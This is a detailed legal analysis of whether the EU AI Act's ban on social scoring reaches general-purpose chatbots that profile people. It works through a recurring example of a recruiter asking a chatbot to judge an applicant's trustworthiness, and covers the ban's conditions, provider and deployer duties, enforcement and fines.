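# Does the Ban on Social Scoring Cover General-Purpose AI That Profiles People?

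## What does the ban on social scoring prohibit?

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its rules set duties for organisations that want to sell or use AI, but Article 5 bans some practices outright, including social scoring. Violating these bans carries the heaviest fines in the Act. Roughly, the ban on social scoring covers AI systems that rate people on their behaviour or characteristics, where the rating then harms them in ways it should not.

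Suppose a recruiter pastes two years of an applicant's social media posts into a chatbot and asks whether the applicant seems trustworthy. The chatbot answers that the applicant comes across as impulsive and a bit unreliable, and the company interviews somebody else. Nobody designed the chatbot to rate people, and most of its users want help drafting emails and summarising documents. Whether the company has broken Article 5 depends on several conditions, and most of their wording dates from 2021, before such chatbots were common.

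### The conditions

The ban is in Article 5(1)(c). It applies when all of the following hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system evaluates or classifies people, singly or as groups, over a certain period of time.
3. The basis for this is their social behaviour, or personal or personality characteristics that are known, inferred or predicted.
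4. The resulting social score leads to detrimental or unfavourable treatment of certain people or groups.
5. That treatment meets at least one of two tests. Either it happens in a social context unrelated to the one the data originally came from (the unrelated-context test), or it is unjustified or out of proportion to the people's social behaviour or its gravity (the disproportion test).

The ban applies only if all five elements are present. The fifth is satisfied if a practice meets either or both of its two tests. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, gives the fullest official reading of Article 5 in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), or the Guidelines for short. The Guidelines group the same elements into three conditions without changing the substance.

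The first condition uses terms from product law, which fits the ban's legal basis, the EU's power to harmonise rules for its internal market. Placing on the market means supplying a system in the EU for the first time in the course of business, for money or free, including through online access. Putting into service means supplying a system to someone for its first use, or bringing one's own system into use. The Act does not define "use". The European Commission reads it broadly, as any use after the system has come onto the market or into service, including misuse the maker could not have foreseen. The recruiter's question is clearly a use on that reading.

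The second condition covers both evaluating and classifying people. Evaluating involves some kind of judgement, while classifying can mean simply sorting people by age or height. The European Commission applies the words "over a certain period of time" to the data, so the information must span a period, and a single rating from one very specific setting should normally not be enough. Grammatically, the words belong to the evaluation, which might suggest that the system has to keep watching somebody for weeks. On the Commission's reading, two years of posts would meet the requirement even if the chatbot needed only seconds to read them.

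For the third condition, social behaviour includes almost anything people do around others, from volunteering to paying debts and obeying traffic rules. Characteristics can be known, inferred or predicted. A known characteristic is one that somebody has given the system as an input, and it can usually be checked. An inferred characteristic is a conclusion drawn from other information. A predicted characteristic is an estimate from patterns and is less than fully accurate. In the hiring case, "impulsive" is an inferred characteristic because the applicant never wrote it and no record contains it.

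The fourth and fifth conditions concern what happens to the person afterwards. In the example, the applicant loses an interview over posts written for friends or followers, not employers. The European Commission offers examples but otherwise calls for a case-by-case assessment of whether the two contexts are "unrelated" and whether losing an interview is disproportionate to a few rash posts.

### The people and products involved

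Article 5(1)(c) covers AI systems and does not use the word "model". A *model* is the trained software underneath a product. OpenAI's GPT models are general-purpose AI models because they can do many different tasks and companies build them into many products. A *system* is something a person can use, such as ChatGPT, which adds an interface and other components to a model.

The ban binds both providers and deployers, in the European Commission's words "each within their respective responsibilities". A *provider* develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority, as the hiring company does in the example. The recruiter is not a deployer, because employees who work within their employer's procedures and under its control do not count as deployers. Neither does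 someone who asks a chatbot about a new flatmate for purely private reasons. One body can be both provider and deployer, such as a public authority that builds and runs its own tool for spotting benefit fraud.

*Profiling* comes from data protection law, where it means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. In the standard example, the German credit agency SCHUFA used software to calculate how likely people were to repay a loan by comparing them with others who had similar characteristics. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, held in December 2023 that this was profiling. The ban never uses the term, but the European Commission treats profiling by an AI system as a form of evaluation that can fall under the ban if the other conditions are met. The recruiter's request also fits the definition of profiling, since the posts are personal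 data and reliability is an aspect of a person.

### Where the text came from

In April 2019, before the ban became law, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a panel of 52 people appointed by the Commission, published its voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which listed "citizen scoring" among the group's critical concerns. The group accepted scoring that was clearly justified and proportionate. It worried most about large-scale, general assessments of someone's "moral personality" or "ethical integrity" across all areas of life, by private companies as well as governments.

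The Commission's proposal for the AI Act, of 21 April 2021, was narrower and would have banned scoring only "by public authorities or on their behalf". Parliament and Council changed the text in several places before adopting it in June 2024.

| | Proposal, April 2021 | AI Act, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose scoring | Public authorities, or others acting for them | Anyone's, public or private |
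| What the system assesses | People's "trustworthiness" | People, in any respect |
| Characteristics that count | Known or predicted | Known, inferred or predicted |
| "For general purpose" in the explanatory recital | Yes | No |

The proposal's limit to public authorities drew criticism early. In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor issued a joint opinion asking for a ban on any type of social scoring. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* quotes their warning that AI social scoring "can lead to discrimination and is against the EU fundamental values". They also pointed out that private firms such as social media companies hold vast amounts of personal data and can score people too. The Council extended the ban to private actors in its negotiating position of December 2022, and Parliament did the same in 2023, but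 the qualifying conditions stayed, so the ban still did not cover every type of social scoring.

The 2021 wording would not have covered the hiring company, a private employer scoring applicants for itself, even though "does this person seem trustworthy?" is almost word for word what the proposal targeted. The final wording can cover the company, whether the recruiter asked about trustworthiness or another trait such as team spirit. The added word "inferred" may matter less, and perhaps only removes a doubt, because a chatbot's guess about somebody's character could arguably have counted as "predicted" already.

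In the 2021 proposal, "for general purpose" described a score that was compiled once and then used for everything, so that the same number could be used to decide on a loan, a train ticket and a school place. "General-purpose AI" describes a model or system that can do many different jobs. A general-purpose chatbot can produce a rating that one landlord uses once, for one flat, while a purpose-built government program could produce a score used in every area of citizens' lives. The 2021 proposal had no rules on general-purpose AI, which were added later in the negotiations. So neither the phrase nor its removal is evidence of whether the drafters meant the ban to cover chatbots.

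The drafters clearly had China in mind, although no provision of the Act names the country. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, unions and civil society groups, cited the Chinese practice when it asked for a stronger ban. A study for the European Parliament on biometric surveillance also referred to the Chinese score. Together, the terms "trustworthiness" and "public authorities" describe the social credit system as Europeans generally imagined it, in which the state watches its citizens, gives each one a score, and grants or withholds benefits accordingly.

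China's social credit system never gave every citizen a single score. At the national level, it has consisted mainly of records on whether businesses comply with regulations. Some cities ran voluntary points schemes for residents, with rewards such as cheaper bus travel. The harshest measure against individuals is a court blacklist that keeps people who evade judgments against them off planes and fast trains. China now has its own limits on scoring.

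This history supports two opposing arguments about the hiring company. The first is that lawmakers wanted to stop an all-encompassing state score, so a recruiter's one-off question to a chatbot is far from the target and a court should read the conditions strictly. The second is that Parliament and Council deleted the words that tied the ban to the Chinese image, and would hardly have extended it to private bodies if a state score had been their only worry. The second argument seems stronger because it rests on the enacted text. But the first still has some support, since one example of a forbidden practice in the Guidelines is a municipality that blacklists "less trustworthy" residents for things like late library books, which looks a lot like the old picture of a Chinese city.

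### Recital 31

EU laws open with a preamble of numbered recitals, which give the reasons for the articles that follow. Recitals help courts interpret an article but cannot override it; the Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding force. Recital 31 covers social scoring. It lists discrimination, exclusion and loss of dignity as harms, and it refers to private as well as public actors.

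The recital describes social scoring as drawing on "multiple data points related to their social behaviour in multiple contexts", but Article 5(1)(c) contains no such requirement. A company that fed a chatbot posts from a single platform could argue that it did not draw on "multiple contexts". The reply would be that a recital cannot add a condition that the article lacks. The recital's last sentence preserves lawful evaluation of people for a specific purpose, and most ordinary credit scoring and staff appraisal relies on that wording.

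### Which version applies today

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission published the Guidelines two days later, but it had approved only the content of a draft, as the cover note, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025), shows. The Commission formally adopted them in July 2025, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which is why the same guidance is given two dates. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives 29 July 2025 as the date from which all official language versions were available.

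No later version has replaced it. On 2 December 2026 the Commission opened a consultation on new draft guidelines, but these cover the bans added to Article 5 this year. The Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* describes them as a complement to the existing text.

The Guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission acknowledges at the outset that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. This matters because in places the Commission goes further than the words of the law. Article 5(1)(c) requires a score "leading to" worse treatment, but the Commission also includes a score that is merely "capable of leading" to it. A court could reject that reading, which has not yet been tested. When the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the ban in March 2026, no authority had announced any action under it. In practice, a cautious company or an authority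 opening its first case will read the Guidelines.

The wording of the ban has also not changed since 2024. The Commission must consider every year whether the list in Article 5 needs changing. In the first such review, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), most of the member states taking part saw no need to amend it, mainly because there was hardly any practical experience to judge by. Lawmakers nevertheless amended Article 5 a few weeks later through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the AI Act in force since 27 July 2026. The official text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds bans on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material, but leaves point (c), the ban on social scoring, unchanged.

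Lawmakers added a paragraph with the two new bans on when a provider is liable for what its system can be made to do. Selling the system is illegal if the forbidden output is its intended purpose, or if that output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not built in adequate safeguards. The paragraph covers only those two bans, and lawmakers have written no equivalent for social scoring.

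## Does the ban reach general-purpose AI, and who answers for it?

A company accused over a chatbot's verdict on an applicant could try to end the case at the first condition, before anyone asks what the chatbot wrote or what happened to the applicant. Its argument would run as follows:

1. Article 5(1)(c) bans placing on the market, putting into service or using "AI systems for the evaluation or classification" of people.
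2. The word "for" refers to the system's purpose, and the provider decides what that purpose is.
3. The provider of a general-purpose chatbot does not offer it for evaluating people.
4. So the chatbot is not a system "for" evaluating people, and nobody breaks the ban by selling it or using it.

Step 1 quotes the law, and step 3 is usually true, since companies market chatbots as assistants for writing, coding and research. The argument therefore depends on step 2. The Act defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider has in mind, based on its instructions, sales material and technical documentation (Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up text of the Act). But Article 5(1)(c) does not use that term, only the word "for".

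The European Commission rejects the argument. It applies the bans to every AI system, including general-purpose ones, and rewords the condition so that a system must be "intended or used for" evaluating people. That phrase is the Commission's own, and a court would have to decide whether the Article's text allows that reading.

### What "for" refers to

The Article bans "the use of AI systems for the evaluation" of people, which can be read in two ways. If "for the evaluation" describes the systems, the ban applies only to AI products made for evaluating people. If it describes the use, the ban applies to any AI product used that way.

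The consequences favour reading "for" as describing how a system is used. Suppose two firms rate applicants from the same posts and reject the same people, one using a screening product and the other using instructions typed into a chatbot. If "for" described only the product, the ban could catch the first firm but never the second, and switching to a more general tool would be a complete defence. The ban on use would also add little, because selling a purpose-built social scoring system is already illegal, so it would mostly catch the customers of sellers who had broken the law.

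The neighbouring bans add weak support. Points (d) to (g) of Article 5(1) cover crime prediction, scraping of facial images, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and each bans putting a system into service "for this specific purpose". Point (c) lacks those words, which suggests that lawmakers did not tie social scoring to a declared purpose in the same way. But the extra words may only be there for emphasis, because the Act already defines putting a system into service as supplying it for its intended purpose.

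Lawmakers were more explicit in the two bans on sexual imagery that they added in 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, makes a deployer's liability depend on the deployer's own purpose. Its recital 12 includes deployers who use a lawful system for the forbidden purpose even though nobody intended the system for it. These rules do not govern social scoring, but they show lawmakers accept that a deployer can break Article 5 with an ordinary product.

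The best argument for the chatbot's user comes from the European Commission's own text, which says the scope of the bans should be "interpreted narrowly" because violations of Article 5 carry the highest fines. But the Commission's phrase "intended or used for" is hardly narrow, and neither is its statement elsewhere that "use" has a broad meaning. A company facing a fine could fairly argue that when a word has two possible meanings, the Commission's own advice is to choose the one that covers fewer people.

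This probably does not exempt the deployer. A court can read the ban's later conditions narrowly, such as what counts as a score and when treatment is disproportionate, and these already exclude most uses of chatbots. Reading the threshold narrowly would be much cruder. A city that had a chatbot rate every resident's trustworthiness, and then cut benefits for those with low ratings, would escape the ban because of the product it chose.

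The argument is stronger for providers. When a company first puts a chatbot on the market, nobody has used it yet, so "for" can only refer to what the company designed or offered it to do. The European Commission nevertheless says providers must not market a system that is "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a prohibited way. It bases this duty only on the fact that the bans cover placing a system on the market, and point (c) does not mention likelihood.

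The 2026 amendments can support either side, so they are weak evidence of what lawmakers thought about chatbots and social scoring. The two new bans include a test of foreseeable misuse and missing safeguards, and a chatbot provider could argue that lawmakers would have written one for social scoring too if they had wanted it. But the new bans needed the test as a limit, because they cover any system "that generates" the forbidden images, which taken literally would outlaw most image generators. The word "for" already limits the social scoring ban. That leaves the wording of point (c), which gives an authority little to use against a provider that neither builds nor advertises a scoring function.

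### When a model becomes a system

The ban covers AI systems, not models, so releasing a model alone does not fall under it. A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers that cannot take questions or return answers by itself. Under the Act's definitions, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, an AI system works out from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Makers of general-purpose models have their own duties under Articles 51 to 55, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists separate Commission guidelines on them. Those guidelines also explain when someone who modifies a model or trains it further takes over its maker's duties.

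A model becomes part of a system when someone adds the components needed to use it, such as a chat window or a program that feeds it documents. Companies often access models through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The European Commission counts API access as one way of placing a system on the market, but companies also supply models without those added components through APIs, so API access alone does not show whether a customer has received a model or a system.

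A company that integrates a model into its own AI system becomes a provider. The Act calls it a "downstream provider", whether the model is its own or someone else's. Suppose the hiring company writes a short program that sends each applicant's posts to a model with the instruction to rate the applicant's reliability from 1 to 10. The company has developed a system and put it into service for itself, so it is both provider and deployer. The system's purpose is to evaluate people, so the argument from the word "for" no longer helps.

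The answer is less clear if a recruiter saves the same instruction inside ChatGPT and reuses it for every applicant. The recruiter's company has arguably given a general system a new purpose. Under Article 25 of the Act, which the European Commission quotes in a footnote, anyone who changes a general-purpose system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk is treated as its provider. The Act has no matching rule for the bans. This matters little for Article 5(1)(c), because the company is responsible for the use as a deployer either way.

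Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they fall under Article 5, so someone who gives away a finished citizen-scoring program is not exempt. Someone who publishes only a model has not released a system, so they do not need the exemption. Responsibility then falls on whoever runs the model. If the hiring company downloads an open model and rates applicants on its own servers, no outside provider can refuse the request, notice the misuse or close the account.

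### What the Commission expects of providers

The European Commission expects each company to take the measures it is best placed to take, given its control over the system. The provider of a general-purpose system should build in "effective and verifiable" safeguards against foreseeable misuse before release, as far as is feasible and proportionate. It should also rule out prohibited practices in its terms of use and explain in its instructions how customers should use the system and what human oversight it needs. After release, the provider should act on misuse it learns of through reports or its own checks. It may monitor whether customers respect its restrictions, but not their activities in general.

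These duties conflict somewhat. A provider that runs a chatbot on its own platform can see what users type and could in principle spot a recruiter rating applicants, but a provider whose customers run the software themselves cannot. A provider that takes the limit on monitoring seriously will learn about misuse mostly from complaints. The law firm Freshfields says the Commission's expectations "may be particularly challenging" for providers of general-purpose systems.

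The European Commission accepts that, where a ban concerns a very specific purpose, providers may have few technical options and may have to rely mainly on instructions, human oversight and restrictions on use. Its example is a general-purpose system that can recognise emotions. The ban on emotion recognition applies only at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and the provider may not know where a customer is using the system. A footnote lists the bans the Commission has in mind, points (d) to (h), which do not include social scoring, point (c).

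On a strict reading, leaving social scoring off the list groups it with manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, the bans in points (a) and (b), for which the Commission expects full technical safeguards. A chatbot provider might then have to train its model to refuse requests to judge somebody's trustworthiness. The grouping has a basis in the text, because the list largely matches the bans that contain the words "for this specific purpose".

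However, the Commission's reason for the allowance applies equally well to social scoring. A provider may see the posts and the recruiter's question, but it does not see whether the applicant lost an interview or whether the recruiter had other grounds. The same question could come from a novelist testing a character, or from someone who wants to know how their own posts come across. Refusing every such question would block much lawful use. The Commission also introduces the allowance with the words "in certain cases, in particular", so the footnote need not be a complete list. A provider can sensibly do no more than refuse the obvious cases, such as a request to rank a town's residents by trustworthiness from their social media, and rely on its terms of use and complaints for the rest.

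### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's customers can read how the company words the ban. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements*, a help page for individual users, developers and businesses, tells them not to use any of its services for practices that Article 5 prohibits. The entry on social scoring follows the Act closely, with some differences:

| | AI Act, Article 5(1)(c) | OpenAI's help page |
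|---|---|---|
| The act itself | Evaluating or classifying people, with a resulting social score | "Assigning a social score", based on classification |
| Behaviour | Social behaviour | Behaviour |
| Characteristics | Known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics | Personal, inferred or predicted characteristics |
| Treatment | Detrimental or unfavourable | Unfavourable |
| Proportion | To the social behaviour or its gravity | To the behaviour |

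Most of these changes look like plain-language editing. Dropping "evaluation" could matter a little, because the recruiter asks for a judgement more than a category. A larger difference is who has to comply. The page addresses customers "located or established in the EU", but the Act also covers deployers elsewhere if someone uses the system's output in the EU. A company in New York that rates applicants for its Paris office could wrongly conclude from the page that the ban does not apply to it.

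The page mentions "certain technical safeguards" without describing them, states that it is not legal advice, and gives no example of a prohibited request. So OpenAI does roughly what the Commission asks of a provider's terms and instructions, but a recruiter could not learn from the page whether asking "does this person seem trustworthy?" is allowed.

### What deployers answer for

The provider's terms do not excuse a deployer that breaks the ban. The European Commission says, for example, that an employer that uses emotion recognition on staff breaks the ban on that practice whether or not its contract with the provider excluded that use. The Commission also expects deployers not to bypass the provider's safeguards. Breaking OpenAI's terms is a matter between the customer and OpenAI, and the customer breaks the law only if the conditions in Article 5 are met.

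The exemption for private use is narrow. The European Commission treats an activity as professional if a person regularly earns money from it, and gives freelancers, journalists and doctors as examples. So a tenant who asks a chatbot about a flatmate is acting privately, but a landlord who lives partly on rent and asks the same about applicants is probably acting professionally. Criminal activity never counts as private, even when nobody profits from it. The exemption covers only the user, so the chatbot's provider keeps all its duties.

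When an employee uses a personal chatbot account for work against company policy, it is unclear whether the employee or the company is the deployer. The European Commission ties deployment to responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how people use it. Its exception for employees assumes that they follow their employer's procedures. A recruiter who breaks those procedures might therefore be the deployer personally, because screening applicants is professional work. But the company would have a weak case for denying responsibility if it knew about the practice or kept acting on the results.

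The ban on social scoring does not mention providers or deployers. PYMNTS's *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act* concludes that the bans also apply to anyone else who places a prohibited system on the market. This makes little difference for chatbots, since the company that launches one is nearly always its provider, but it could matter for an importer who brings a foreign scoring product into the EU.

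### Who enforces the ban, and since when

Commentators give two dates for the start of enforcement, 2 August 2025 and 2 August 2026. The European Commission wrote in its Guidelines that the chapters on governance, enforcement and penalties would apply from the earlier date.

Article 113 of the Act sets 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and lists exceptions. The chapters on governance and penalties are among the exceptions and started to apply in August 2025. Most of the articles on market surveillance are not, including Article 74 on the supervision of AI systems, Article 79 on the procedure for risky systems and Article 85 on complaints. Article 78, on confidentiality, is in the same part of the Act and is listed as an exception, so the omission of its neighbours was almost certainly deliberate. The law provided for fines from August 2025, but the Act's own procedures for investigating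 a company or receiving a complaint have applied only since August 2026.

The ban has applied since February 2025, even without a working authority. The European Commission points out that people can rely on it directly in national courts and ask for an injunction, a court order to stop a practice.

National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of ordinary products, do most of the enforcing. They can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation, not only the person affected. Member states had to name their authorities by August 2025. Some were late, and the European Union cites the delay as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems.

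The 2026 amendments moved sole charge of some systems built on general-purpose models from national authorities to the AI Office. This applies when the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* says the change took effect on 2 August 2026. The exceptions include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, in critical infrastructure, in the courts, and some systems provided by police, border authorities or banks. The AI Office also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

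This sole charge covers providers, and deployers only if they belong to the provider's own group. All other deployers stay under national supervision, so the two sides of a single chatbot conversation can have different supervisors:

| Situation | Provider and its supervisor | Deployer and its supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter asks ChatGPT about an applicant | OpenAI: AI Office | Hiring company: national authority |
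| A start-up sells an applicant-rating tool built on OpenAI's model | Start-up: national authority | Hiring company: national authority |
| The hiring company builds its own tool on an open model | Hiring company: national authority | Hiring company: national authority |
| A tenant asks ChatGPT about a flatmate | OpenAI: AI Office | None, since the use is private |

If a national authority investigating the hiring company suspected that OpenAI had ignored known misuse, it would have to send the AI Office a reasoned request because it could not act against OpenAI itself. The AI Office would have four months to say whether it would act. Under the amendments the European Union adopted in July 2026, the AI Office can order access to a system, inspect business premises, accept binding commitments and impose fines. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover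 on a company that does not comply.

Legally, the AI Office is the Commission, so the Commission both wrote the Guidelines and applies them to the providers of the best-known chatbots. It will presumably stand by its view that providers must not market systems that are "reasonably likely" to be misused. A provider that disagrees can go to the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

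### Proof and fines

The European Commission wants providers and deployers to show during an inspection that their practice is legitimate. They should be able to explain how the system works and what data it used, and to show that they collected the data lawfully and that it came from a related social context. They should also show that the system performs as intended and that any worse treatment was justified and proportionate.

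The hiring company would struggle with nearly all of this. It cannot explain why the chatbot called the applicant "impulsive", and OpenAI may not be able to either. The company would also have to connect posts from the applicant's social life to the job. It could not easily show that the chatbot was performing as intended, since the chatbot was not intended to judge character. A company that bought a dedicated screening product would at least have documentation for it. So general-purpose systems may get past the threshold question more easily than dedicated ones but do worse when an inspector asks for evidence.

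The Commission probably cannot shift the burden of proof through guidelines, however. Article 5 does not shift it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees the presumption of innocence, which the Commission lists among the rights the bans serve. The provisions on access to the case file in the EU's amendments mention information that the AI Office needs "to prove an infringement", which suggests that the authority bears the burden of proof. In practice, companies should expect to produce this evidence, but a court reviewing a fine would probably require more from the authority than a company's failure to produce it.

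The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A group with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €140 million. Below €500 million in turnover, the fixed sum is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. The 2026 amendments extended this lower maximum to slightly larger companies for lesser violations, but not for violations of Article 5. Each member state decides whether its authorities can fine public bodies, so the city that rates its residents might face an order to stop but no fine.

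### The Dutch consultation and the record so far

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, asked for public input on the ban before it took effect. DataGuidance, a service that tracks privacy law, reports that the authority set out the ban's conditions and had already consulted on manipulative AI and emotion recognition.

Civil society groups wanted a strict reading. CAIDP Europe, the European branch of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked for an unambiguous ban without loopholes and cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax office wrongly pursued families for fraud. Amnesty International Nederland (2025) responded jointly with the digital rights group Bits of Freedom and a Dutch association of human rights lawyers. Their response discussed the human rights risks of scoring before answering the authority's questions.

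The authority published a summary of the replies in 2025. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks feedback on AI social scoring prohibition*, respondents warned that transparency alone cannot guarantee fewer unfair outcomes, and that even lawful scoring risks bias and discrimination. The warning about transparency applies to the Commission's approach to evidence, which relies heavily on companies explaining their systems. An employer could fully document which chatbot it used and which posts it pasted in, and still have denied the applicant an interview because of a guess.

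The Future of Privacy Forum found in March 2026 that no authority had announced any action under the ban. The Act's surveillance and complaint procedures began to apply five months later and are still only four months old. Regulators have meanwhile looked into a general-purpose system for other reasons. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists formal investigations by the Commission, the Irish data protection authority and two British regulators into AI-generated sexualised images, such as those made with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Victims and journalists could see those images, but a rejected applicant usually has no way of knowing that a recruiter consulted a chatbot, and so has little reason to complain.

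## When does a language model's judgement of a person count as a score?

A chatbot can judge a person in many forms, and the form depends mostly on how the user words the request. Suppose three recruiters at the hiring company give a chatbot the same material, the messages that one applicant posted in an online forum over two years:

- One asks for a reliability rating between 0 and 1, and the chatbot answers "reliability 0.34".
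- Another asks whether the applicant belongs under high, medium or low trust, and the chatbot answers "low trust".
- A third asks what the applicant is like, and the chatbot writes a paragraph about an impulsive person who becomes evasive when other members ask for an explanation.

Any of these answers could keep the applicant from getting an interview. But the ban applies only if the AI system evaluates or classifies people and a "social score" leads to the worse treatment. The number and the label almost certainly count as scores. It is less clear whether the description does.

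### Evaluation, classification and score

The Act does not define "evaluation", "classification" or "score". Point (c) mentions a score only once, in the clause about "the social score leading to" worse treatment. The European Commission lists forms that a score can take, such as a number between 0 and 1, a ranking or a label. "Reliability 0.34", "fourth of five applicants" and "low trust" would all fit.

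The number looks more scientific than the label but may not be. In *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* (2025), the legal scholar Nathan Genicot explains how developers normally build a credit scoring system. They collect data on past borrowers, separate those who repaid from those who did not, and look for the combination of characteristics that best predicts repayment. The system then rates new applicants on those characteristics. A chatbot that writes "0.34" has usually made no such comparison, and nobody could say which outcome occurs 34 percent of the time.

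The company might therefore argue that the figure is not a real score because the Commission elsewhere describes social scoring as a "probabilistic value", but this defence is weak. The Commission uses that phrase only to distinguish AI scoring from customer ratings, and its list of the forms a score can take does not depend on how the system arrived at the number. Accepting this defence would also reward the company for choosing the less careful method.

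Classifying people, unlike evaluating them, need not involve a judgement, so a chatbot that groups applicants by home district classifies them even if it doesn't judge them. Amnesty International Nederland and its partners told the Dutch data protection authority that the difference doesn't matter, because the ban attaches the same consequences to both. That seems right as a reading of the text, but it leaves open whether every classification produces a score. The Commission describes a system that evaluates or classifies people "and assigns them scores", and a label such as "lives in the north of the city" doesn't seem like a social score.

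### Whether a description of character is a score

The argument for counting the description as a score starts from the words "the social score". Point (c) has not mentioned a score before, so "the" must refer to the result of the evaluation or classification. The Dutch authority also assumed that a social score is the result of an evaluation or classification in one of its consultation questions, which Amnesty International Nederland reprints. On that reading, a score can take any form, including a paragraph judging somebody's character.

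The Commission's list does not exclude judgements written in prose, because the Commission introduces the number, the ranking and the label with "such as". "Impulsive" and "evasive" would each be a label if the chatbot had written only that word. It would be strange if "low trust" counted as a score and a paragraph of reasons for distrust did not, because a company could then avoid the ban by asking for full sentences.

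On the other hand, each of the Commission's examples gives a person a position relative to other people: 0.34 is less than 0.5, fourth comes after third, and "low trust" is below "medium trust". The description does not give the applicant such a position, and two recruiters could draw different conclusions from it, since one might want somebody impulsive for a sales job. Courts also tend to assume that each word in a law has a purpose. If every evaluation were a score, lawmakers could have left the score out and written "with the evaluation leading to" worse treatment.

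The Commission's account of profiling also helps the company somewhat. It takes its wording from guidance that European data protection authorities issued in 2017, in which profiling means evaluating people in order to place them in a category or group. For free-form prose, this is arguably narrower than the definition in data protection law, though the Future of Privacy Forum considers it broader. The legal definition requires only an evaluation of aspects of a person, which the chatbot's paragraph contains, while under the 2017 wording the evaluation is meant to end in a category.

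The Guidelines also mention that personality characteristics may involve profiles of individuals "as personalities". This passage is about the characteristics a score is based on, not what counts as a score, although its wording seems at first to be meant for chatbots. It could even suggest that a character description is material from which somebody later makes a score.

A court would probably look at what the description contains. A verdict such as "I would not rely on this person" is effectively a label and should count as a score, while a description that only reports that the applicant missed two deadlines and apologised for one summarises without evaluating them. The paragraph in the example is closer to a verdict, because a recruiter can hardly read "impulsive" and "evasive" as neutral. The company could still reasonably argue that the paragraph is not a score, since it gives the applicant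 no rank or grade.

### When a person or a program turns the description into a grade

This dispute matters only if nothing else in the company's process is a score. A company with hundreds of applicants will rarely stop at a written description of each. It might have a program send every description back to the model and ask it to answer "invite" or "reject". The system as a whole then produces a label, even though one of its steps produces prose.

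A recruiter might do the same by hand and enter two stars out of five in a spreadsheet. The European Commission still includes a score written by a human if it was created "with the assistance of" an AI system and the AI output played a sufficiently important role in producing it. The AI output meets that condition if the recruiter read only the chatbot's description before choosing two stars, but it may not if the recruiter also spoke to three former employers.

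The hardest case for an authority is a recruiter who reads the model's description of an applicant, writes nothing down and interviews somebody else. The decision not to invite the applicant cannot be the score, because the Commission requires the score to cause the worse treatment, and a decision cannot cause itself. So the ban applies only if the description is a score. If it is not, a company that writes nothing down would have a better defence than one that keeps proper records, which is another reason for a court to count the description as a score.

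The three answers also leave people different amounts to decide. Genicot points out that a scoring system becomes a decision when somebody sets a threshold. With "reliability 0.34", the company has to choose a cut-off, and it can explain and defend that choice. With "low trust", the chatbot has already applied a cut-off, and the recruiter does not know what it is. With the description, nobody has set a cut-off, and the decision depends on the impression the description makes on the recruiter.

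Readers seem likely to rely too much on a fluent character description and to forget what it leaves out. Respondents to the Dutch consultation cited research showing that people rely too much on social scores, PPC Land reports, although that research does not establish the same for prose. In a separate Dutch consultation on human involvement in automated decisions, organisations said that people can concentrate on the information in front of them and forget what is missing.

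### Social behaviour and personal characteristics

The ban also requires the evaluation to be based on people's social behaviour or on their personal or personality characteristics. The forum messages easily meet this condition. The European Commission says that social behaviour "usually" covers data from multiple sources, so a single forum could be enough.

It is less clear which behaviour is not social. Genicot asks whether interactions on social media would count while browsing history would not, and notes that the social sciences have never agreed on what the term means. Amnesty International Nederland wants a broad interpretation, and its examples stretch the term. Until June 2023 the Dutch student finance agency DUO used an algorithm to pick students for home visits to check for misuse of the grant for those living away from home. One criterion was the distance between a student's home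 and their parents' address, which Amnesty treats as social behaviour. Amnesty also treats "single mother", a criterion in the Dutch tax authority's model for childcare benefits, as social behaviour, though most people would call that a circumstance.

Such borderline cases rarely matter here, because whatever falls outside social behaviour will usually count as a personal characteristic. The Commission's examples of personal characteristics include sex, health, income, household members, address and type of car. They also include "reliability" and "behaviour", which are also in data protection law's definition of profiling. So the reliability that the recruiter asked the chatbot to rate is a personal characteristic.

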